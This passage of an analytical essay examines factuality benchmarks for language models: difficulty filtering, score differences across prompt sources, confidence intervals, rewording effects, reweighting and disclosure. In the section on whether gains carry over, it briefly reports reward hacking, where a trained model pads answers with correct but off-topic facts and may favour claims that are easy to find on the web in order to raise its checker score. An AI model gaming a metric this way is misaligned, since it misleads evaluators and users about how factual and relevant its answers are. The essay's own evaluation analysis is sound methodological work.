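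Using several models makes the selection less dependent on any one of them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, started with 2,665 multiple-choice questions about everyday life in Taiwan and dropped those that all seven of their selection models answered correctly, which left 1,696. The models' average score fell from 73.2% to 57.9%, exactly as the formula above predicts. They then repeated the selection, leaving out one model at a time and testing it on the questions that remained. Scores fell by 8 to 16 points, and mid-strength models scored within about 3 points of the models used for selection. The ranking stayed the same except for two models that had been less than a point apart.

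They also tested Qwen3.8-27B, which was not one of the seven models used to filter the questions. It scored 72.0% on the full set and 59.0% on the selected one, so it must have answered about 95% of the discarded questions correctly. The questions that were easy for the seven models were therefore easy for this one too. However, this filter was mild, since it removed only questions that all seven models had answered correctly. A filter that keeps only questions that every model got wrong depends much more on which models it uses.

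Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, used the stricter kind of filter for FACTS Parametric. Its questions reflect what many users ask about, and some keep the style of a search query, such as "kevin abstract hometown". Because popular subjects tend to be easy, they took the least frequent of the eligible topics. They then kept only the questions that five open-weight models all failed to answer. They chose open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, so that the filter would not be biased against the proprietary models they planned to test. Three human annotators then checked each question and answer.

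The five open-weight models scored zero on the selected questions in the selection run, but Gemini 3 Pro got 76.4% of them right, GPT-5 about 56% and Claude 4.5 Opus about 31%. Two rounds of selection removed most of the easy questions, so these figures don't measure accuracy on what users ask.

In general, a filter changes the mix of difficulty behind a score. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, calculate how far a mismatched mix can distort a comparison between two models. Difficulty runs from 0 to 1. Let *W* be the average distance the questions would have to move along this scale to match the mix we care about, and let *L* be the fastest rate at which the gap between the two models changes with difficulty. Then

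error in the measured gap ≤ L × W

If *W* is 0.1 and *L* is 0.5, the measured gap is off by at most 5 points. A model that leads by more than that on the mix we care about will also lead on the benchmark. Sun and colleagues examined 25 benchmarks in fields such as mathematics, coding and medicine. In ten of them, *W* was at least 0.1 compared with an even spread of difficulty, which they used because they had no better information about what the mix should be. To apply the formula to real use, builders would need to know how hard users' questions are, which they can't learn from a set containing only hard questions.

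Hard sets also become easier as models improve. The seven models Huang and colleagues tested scored between 46.9% and 74.6% on the selected questions. Within six weeks, 22 of the 108 models on the public leaderboard had scored above that range, and the best had reached 91.6%. Older sets can stay useful much longer for smaller models. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), a study of how to make long answers more factual, still used the hard splits of FACTORY and FactBench to test models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

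## Comparing scores from different prompt sources

The same checker can give one model very different scores on prompts from different sources. Song and colleagues showed this in 2024, when they used VeriScore to test 16 models on 50 prompts from each of six sources. The newest model, GPT-4o, dates from May 2024, so the scores don't describe current models. But every model answered prompts from all six sources and was scored by the same checker, so a difference in one model's scores between sources can't come from a change of model or checker.

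| Source | Prompts | Verifiable claims per sentence | GPT-4o's precision | Average precision, 16 models | Rank correlation with overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Written by GPT-4 | 2.24 | 85.4% | 81.7% | 0.78 |
| FreshBooks | Paragraphs of recent non-fiction to continue | 2.31 | 68.8% | 55.5% | 0.73 |
| ELI5 | Reddit questions | 1.71 | 67.1% | 61.1% | 0.82 |
| AskHistorians | Reddit questions | 1.90 | 54.2% | 45.7% | 0.73 |
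| Biographies | Names in a fixed sentence | 2.08 | 53.5% | 36.8% | 0.83 |
| ShareGPT | Users' requests to ChatGPT | 0.92 | 49.3% | 47.8% | 0.56 |

The claims per sentence are for GPT-4's answers, and the averages are calculated from the published scores. All 16 models had their highest precision on LongFact, the only set written by a language model. GPT-4o's precision was 36 points lower on ShareGPT than on LongFact. However, the biography requests, which didn't come from real chatbot use, were about as hard for GPT-4o as ShareGPT and harder for the average model. A simple division into real and artificial prompts therefore doesn't explain the results.

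The order of the models changed too. These are some of the F1@K scores, which combine precision with recall:

| Model | LongFact | ELI5 | AskHistorians | ShareGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 71.7 | 61.4 | 51.5 |
| GPT-4 | 85.9 | 70.7 | 56.6 | 53.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 83.6 | 63.4 | 49.8 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 78.0 | 64.9 | 51.1 | 51.4 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 72.0 | 58.8 | 41.2 | 54.8 |

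Mistral 7B v0.2, a small open model, came eleventh on LongFact and first on ShareGPT, while GPT-4o fell from first place to joint fifth.

The rank correlations in the first table are values of Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings one pair of models at a time:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The published values compare each source's ranking with the ranking by overall average, which includes that source, so they somewhat overstate the agreement. We can avoid this by comparing two sources directly from their scores. LongFact and ShareGPT put 90 of the 120 pairs of models in the same order and 29 in opposite orders, with one tie, so τ is 0.51. For the two Reddit forums, τ is about 0.82.

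Ten of the 29 reversals involve Mistral 7B v0.2. Many of the others involve pairs of models with almost equal scores on ShareGPT, where 11 of the 16 models scored between 48.6 and 54.8.

### Unsupported claims and false claims

VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported. In the sample that annotators labelled, about 42% of claims were inconclusive and 2.8% were contradicted. GPT-4o's 36-point gap between LongFact and ShareGPT therefore doesn't mean that false statements were 36 points more common on ShareGPT.

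Nearly all the inconclusive claims (128 of 135) lacked evidence, and the other seven had conflicting evidence. Song and colleagues looked further into 15 of the 135. They confirmed one by reading the full web page and found weak evidence against another. Two were too vague to check, and the other 11 remained unsettled.

The published labels pool claims from all the sources, so we don't know how many of each source's unsupported claims were false. We can still see how much that number matters by applying the pooled mix of 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive claims to both sources.

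| Share of inconclusive claims that are false | False claims, LongFact | False claims, ShareGPT | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 3.2% | 2.3 points |
| 43% | 6.8% | 23.6% | 16.8 points |
| All | 14.6% | 50.7% | 36.1 points |

The 43% comes from FactBench, whose annotators found that 57% of a sample of undecidable claims were factual. The middle row is the most plausible of the three, but the share of undecidable claims that are factual could easily differ by prompt source.

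One reason is that some prompts lead to claims that are harder to look up. Song and colleagues found that claims from ELI5 answers averaged 12 words, compared with 7 for claims from biographies. A longer claim often asserts a connection between facts. For example, a search can confirm that Chuck Norris won a karate championship in 1968, but is much less likely to confirm that the win "solidified" his reputation. The checker may reject such a claim even if it is true.

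Some ShareGPT prompts ask for code or a poem, and a good answer may contain no verifiable claims. Such an answer still gets an F1@K of zero. Average precision may also count it as zero, since GPT-4o's was only 5.3% on a separate set of short-story prompts. If a fifth of GPT-4o's ShareGPT answers had no verifiable claims and counted as zero, its average precision would be 61.6% on the rest, compared with 49.3% overall.

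F1@K also has a different scale for each source. An answer with 11 supported claims has full recall on ShareGPT, where K is 11, but only 34% recall on LongFact, where K is 32. Scores are higher on LongFact even though its higher K makes them harder to achieve. The higher K helps explain GPT-4o's lead over Mistral 7B v0.2 on LongFact, which was 14.7 points in F1@K but only 2.2 points in precision (85.4% to 83.2%). Most of the F1@K lead came from recall, because GPT-4o's answers averaged 26 sentences and Mistral's averaged 16.

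### What 50 prompts can show

Mistral's lead on ShareGPT was 3.3 points. To judge whether that could be chance, we need to know how much scores vary from one prompt to the next. Song and colleagues don't report this, so assume a standard deviation of 30 points, which is plausible for scores that can be anywhere from 0 to 100. The standard error of a model's average over *n* prompts is then

30 ÷ √n

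or 4.2 points for 50 prompts. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction, so GPT-4o's 51.5 could easily have been 45 or 58 with another 50 prompts from the same log.

Because both models answered the same prompts, we can compare them one prompt at a time and cancel out some of the variation. If the two averages have the same standard error *SE*, and *r* is the correlation between the models' scores on individual prompts, the standard error of the difference is

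SE × √(2 × (1 − r))

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this paired calculation and encourages developers to publish the differences, their standard errors and the correlations. In our example, the result depends on *r* as follows.

| Correlation between the models' scores | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval for Mistral's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | −8.5 to 15.1 |
| 0.5 | 4.2 | −5.0 to 11.6 |
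| 0.8 | 2.7 | −2.0 to 8.6 |

Every interval includes zero, so the 3.3-point lead doesn't show that Mistral was better on ShareGPT. With a correlation of 0.5, the interval around such a lead would need about 320 prompts to exclude zero. These intervals use a normal approximation, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends for sets of more than 100 questions, so they are less accurate with only 50 prompts.

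The evidence that GPT-4o's advantage shrank is stronger. It led by 14.7 points on LongFact and trailed by 3.3 on ShareGPT, a change of 18 points. Under the same assumptions and with a correlation of 0.5, the interval for that change runs from about 6 to 30 points. This interval somewhat overstates the evidence, because the pair stands out among 120 possible pairs, and some large changes will occur by chance.

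Even a large prompt set may not separate models with similar scores. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed the results of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with thousands of questions, and corrected for the 36 pairwise comparisons among them. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were not statistically significant. A ranking from 50 prompts therefore deserves much less trust.

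### Whether gains carry over

Improving a model on one kind of prompt may not improve its answers to other kinds. The 2025 study *Learning to Reason for Factuality* provides some evidence on this from six test sets. Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B by having it write several answers to each prompt and rewarding those with high precision that a judge model also preferred to the original model's answer. They used VeriScore to measure precision both during training and in the final test.

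| Test set | Prompts | Precision before | Precision after | Fall in unsupported share | Answers preferred to the original model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Written by GPT-4 | 60.0% | 79.4% | 48.5% | 65.2% |
| FAVA | Information-seeking queries | 48.3% | 70.3% | 42.6% | 51.3% |
| AlpacaFact | Instructions from users | 60.2% | 79.7% | 49.0% | 50.4% |
| Biographies | Names in a fixed sentence | 25.9% | 47.1% | 28.6% | 59.8% |
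| FACTORY, hard split | Written mainly by Llama models | 22.2% | 54.8% | 41.9% | 47.1% |
| FactBench, Hard tier | Chatbot users' requests | 53.3% | 77.1% | 51.0% | 52.8% |

Precision rose by at least 19 points on every set, including those with users' own requests. FACTORY gained the most points, but FactBench had the largest relative fall in unsupported claims.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't cleanly test whether gains transfer between sources, because the training prompts imitated both. Chen and colleagues wanted prompts that real people might type and that also called for facts, so they had a language model write them after seeing examples from WildChat and LongFact. To test transfer, they would have to train one copy of the model on users' prompts and another on generated ones, then test each copy on both.

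The checker is also shared. A model trained to score well on VeriScore might learn to make claims that are easy to find on the web, which would raise its score on any prompt set scored with VeriScore. Chen and colleagues used a different implementation of the checker for training but acknowledge that the risk remains. They did not run a human evaluation because of the cost.

Some gains may also come from less relevant answers. In early experiments, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Adding a judge's preference to the reward reduced this problem. But FACTORY is the only set where the judge in the final test preferred the trained model's answers less than half the time, so the 32.6-point gain on FACTORY may come partly from accurate statements that didn't answer the question.

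The ranking of two training methods also depended on the test set. The method in the table scored 77.1% on FactBench and 54.8% on FACTORY. An alternative, which trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, scored higher on FactBench (79.7%) but lower on FACTORY (50.9%). The judge also rated the alternative's answers less useful on all six sets, a difference that precision doesn't measure.

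### What rewording changes

Prompt sources differ in wording as well as subject. If wording strongly affects errors, two prompt sets on the same subjects could still give different scores.

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested 16 open models on multiple-choice factuality questions and varied how they presented each question. In most of the tests they only shuffled the options or the examples. For Wiki-FACTOR, where a model picks the true continuation of a text, they used a program to paraphrase the questions. Accuracy varied little across versions, with a standard deviation of about 1 point. But the six models in their main results changed their answers on 37–47% of the questions in at least one version.

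The two findings are consistent if about as many answers change from right to wrong as from wrong to right. The average score can therefore stay about the same while the set of questions a model gets wrong changes substantially.

These percentages partly reflect the way the researchers count. A question counts as changed if any two versions get different answers, so the share rises with the number of versions. Suppose a model departs from its usual answer 5% of the time, independently for each version. With ten versions, it would do so at least once on

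1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

of questions. Ganesh and colleagues also didn't check that every paraphrase kept the original meaning, and the models are older than most of those in the VeriScore study. The results still matter for difficulty filtering, because a prompt that a model failed may simply have had an unlucky wording.

Rewording a whole set of questions can also change the average score. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared models' accuracy on original benchmark questions and on many samples of paraphrases. It found that the ranking of models stayed largely the same, but benchmarks may overestimate what models can do. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on programming requests that can't be fulfilled. Hallucination rates differed by 21 percentage points between requests framed as documentation and requests framed as questions. This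 estimated effect is large but imprecise, with a 95% interval of 8 to 34 points.

The kind of rewording matters most when comparing users' prompts with generated ones, because users often leave out details. In *What Makes a Good Query?*, Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) searched 369,837 benchmark questions for features associated with more hallucination. They had GPT-4o answer six paraphrases of each question and sorted the questions into safe, borderline and risky by how many answers were wrong.

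Questions that lacked specific detail had 2.4 times the odds of being in a riskier group, after adjusting for other features of the wording. If a specific question had a 20% chance of being risky, an otherwise similar vague one would have a chance of about 37%. Nested clauses were also associated with higher risk, while clearly answerable questions had about a third the odds of other questions. Rare words made little difference.

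This suggests that generated prompts may be easier partly because they are complete. However, Watson and colleagues compared different questions instead of varying the detail in the same question. They tested only one model and used a language model to label the questions' features. Their estimates for vague wording come from reasonably comparable questions, but their estimates for answerability don't, because answerable and unanswerable questions differ in too many other ways.

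### Studies that vary the source

We found no study from 2025 or 2026 that varies only the source of the prompts in a factuality test. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) comes closest. It tested systems that search a collection of documents and pass what they find to a language model. The same systems received about 100 human questions and 100 questions written by GPT-4o for each of four document collections. Two of the collections belonged to a software company, and the human questions for those came from people using its chatbots.

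The systems consistently did worse on the human questions than on the generated ones. Both kinds of question gave similar rankings when the systems differed in how many passages they retrieved. When the systems used different language models to write the answers, the two rankings often disagreed, and on some measures they were nearly reversed.

The human and generated questions also required different kinds of information. One human question was "How many state parks are there in Virginia?", whose answer depends on the year. A generated question about the same collection was about which award Ethan Peck won at a particular film festival in 2009. Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that this mismatch and a style that favours some models may explain the disagreement.

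The disagreement is also less certain than it looks, because each ranking included at most five language models. Five models make ten pairs, so one reversed pair lowers Kendall's τ by 0.2. For the two company collections, an expert produced the reference answers by editing the deployed chatbot's answers, which could also favour systems that phrase things as that chatbot did.

*Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) comes closer to controlling for format, because it reformatted human questions before comparing them with generated ones. The rank correlation between the two was 0.92 when Llama 4 Maverick wrote the questions and 0.74 when GPT-4.1 mini did. One set from GPT-4.1 mini was so easy that every model scored near 100%. Agreement with human questions therefore depends on the generator, so findings about one may not apply to another.

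Research on simulated users has the best-controlled design, although it doesn't measure factuality. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 tasks with the same AI agent. The simulated customers gave more information at the start and pushed back less often when something went wrong, and these differences could change how often the agent succeeded. A factuality study could use this design by giving people and models the same information need and asking each to write a prompt for it.

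### Designing a fair comparison

A fair comparison requires keeping everything except the prompts the same. The models need the same instructions, length limits and web access for both sources, and one checker has to verify both sets of answers by searching the web at about the same time. This would avoid the change of grader in OpenAI's GPT-5 results and the uneven stored evidence in FactRBench. People should also check a sample of the checker's verdicts for each source, because a checker that works well on biographies may be worse on explanations.

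The next step is to match prompts by topic. For each user prompt about medicines, for example, the builder picks a generated one on the same topic, ideally about something equally well known. It is best to report the gap both before and after matching. If generated prompts are easier mainly because they avoid obscure subjects, matching removes a real difference between the sources, and only the unmatched gap shows it.

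Rewriting can then separate the effect of wording from the choice of question. A model or an editor rewrites each user's question in the generator's style and each generated question in a user's style, which gives four sets. Suppose that a model has these error rates:

| | User's wording | Generator's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Questions users asked | 14% | 11% |
| Questions the generator chose | 8% | 6% |

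An ordinary comparison would show only the 14% and the 6%. Changing the wording accounts for 3 points on the users' questions and 2 on the generator's, an average of 2.5. Changing the questions accounts for 6 or 5 points, depending on the wording, an average of 5.5. The two averages add up to the full 8-point gap, most of which comes from the choice of question in this example.

Rewriting prompts to test the effect of style has to preserve their meaning. *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context* (2026) found that rewriting questions raised benchmark accuracy by an average of 0.13, or 13 percentage points if accuracy runs from 0 to 1. An editor who tidies up "is reunion ok to visit after the cyclone" and adds the cyclone's name and date changes the question as well as its style. The style test should leave such missing details out, and a separate version of the prompts can measure the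 effect of adding them.

*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) had language models rewrite test questions in the styles of different people and told them not to add information. Other models then checked whether the correct answer still followed from the new text, and the study dropped doubtful cases even if that meant losing some good ones. Open questions have no single reference answer to check against, so a person would have to compare the original and rewritten versions of at least a sample. Paraphrasing each prompt within its own style would also show whether rewriting itself changes the error rate.

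The results should show supported, contradicted and undecidable claims separately. If the share of undecidable claims is 15 percentage points higher in answers to users' prompts than in answers to model-written ones, but the share of contradicted claims is the same, users' prompts may lead to answers that are harder to check without causing more errors. The benchmark's builder could then have people investigate a random sample of the undecidable claims from each source.

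Since each rewritten prompt has an original, evaluators can compare error rates in pairs. If within-pair differences have a standard deviation of 25 points, 600 pairs give a standard error of about 1 point, which is enough to detect a 3-point effect of wording. When calculating the margin of error, evaluators have to treat all versions of a question as one group, because paraphrases of the same question are not independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this by resampling whole questions.

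### Reweighting to a target population

The scores still reflect each prompt set's mix of topics, so the builder has to reweight them by each topic's share of the target population. In this invented example, each source supplies 500 prompts.

| | Target share | Users' prompts | Error | Generated prompts | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice | 50% | 100 | 12% | 150 | 8% |
| General facts | 30% | 350 | 5% | 200 | 4% |
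| Health | 20% | 50 | 20% | 150 | 15% |
| Unweighted average | | | 7.9% | | 8.5% |
| Average with target shares | | | 11.5% | | 8.2% |

The generated prompts look slightly harder before reweighting, even though the model makes fewer errors on them in every topic. Their overall error rate is higher because they include three times as many health questions. When both sets are weighted to the same topic shares, the error rate is 3.3 points higher on the users' prompts.

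Reweighting also makes the result less certain, because it gives heavy weight to topics with few prompts. If the error rate of a single answer has a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error for the users' prompts rises from 0.9 to 1.2 points. The 95% interval for the 3.3-point difference is then about 0.3 to 6.3 points. A benchmark builder who knows the target shares in advance can avoid most of this loss of precision by collecting more prompts on practical advice.

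The shares should be fixed before anyone sees the scores, as *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* did with its three weightings of MMLU. Otherwise a developer could try several populations and publish the best score. If no usage data exist to set the shares, *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* suggests reporting how widely the error rate varies between domains.

Reweighting corrects only for differences that the topic labels capture. Suppose the builder kept the 50 health prompts in the example because earlier models had failed on them, and the error rate on ordinary health questions is 8%. The true average for the target population would be 9.1%, but the calculation would still give 11.5%, because changing the weight on health can't restore the easy questions that the builder removed. Reweighting also can't correct for faulty prompts, unusual wording or mistakes by the checker unless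 the builder has labelled and measured them.

Reweighting by topic can't correct for a topic that is missing from the prompt set. If legal questions make up 10% of the target population and the prompt set has none, the error rate on them could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. If the error rate on everything else is 11.5%, the overall rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 20%.

### What to disclose about the prompts

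Most of these calculations are impossible with what benchmark builders usually publish. Song and colleagues' paper, for instance, is unusually detailed, but readers can't work out how many claims were undecidable on each source. A benchmark report should include the following:

- The target population, or a plain statement that the score is only for ranking models or finding weaknesses.
- Where the prompts came from, when people or models wrote them, in which languages, and which users or subjects the source excludes.
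- The number of prompts left after each selection step, with the exact rule for each step.
- The models that wrote, screened or filtered the prompts, the instructions they received, and any tested models from the same families.
- The topic shares, with the number of prompts and the error rate for each topic, so that readers can apply their own weights.
- The estimated share of faulty prompts, who checked for them, and whether the check came before or after difficulty filtering.
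- Separate figures for supported, contradicted and undecidable claims, refusals, and answers with nothing to check.
- The standard errors of scores and of differences between models, with related prompts treated as one group.
- The prompts themselves, together with the models' answers and the checker's verdicts.

A company that tests models on private conversations can't publish the prompts. It could still report how it selected them and what share covers each topic, let an outside auditor read a random sample, and run the same models and checker on a public set. Outsiders could reproduce the public results, and the difference between scores on the two sets would show how well the public prompts substitute for the private ones.
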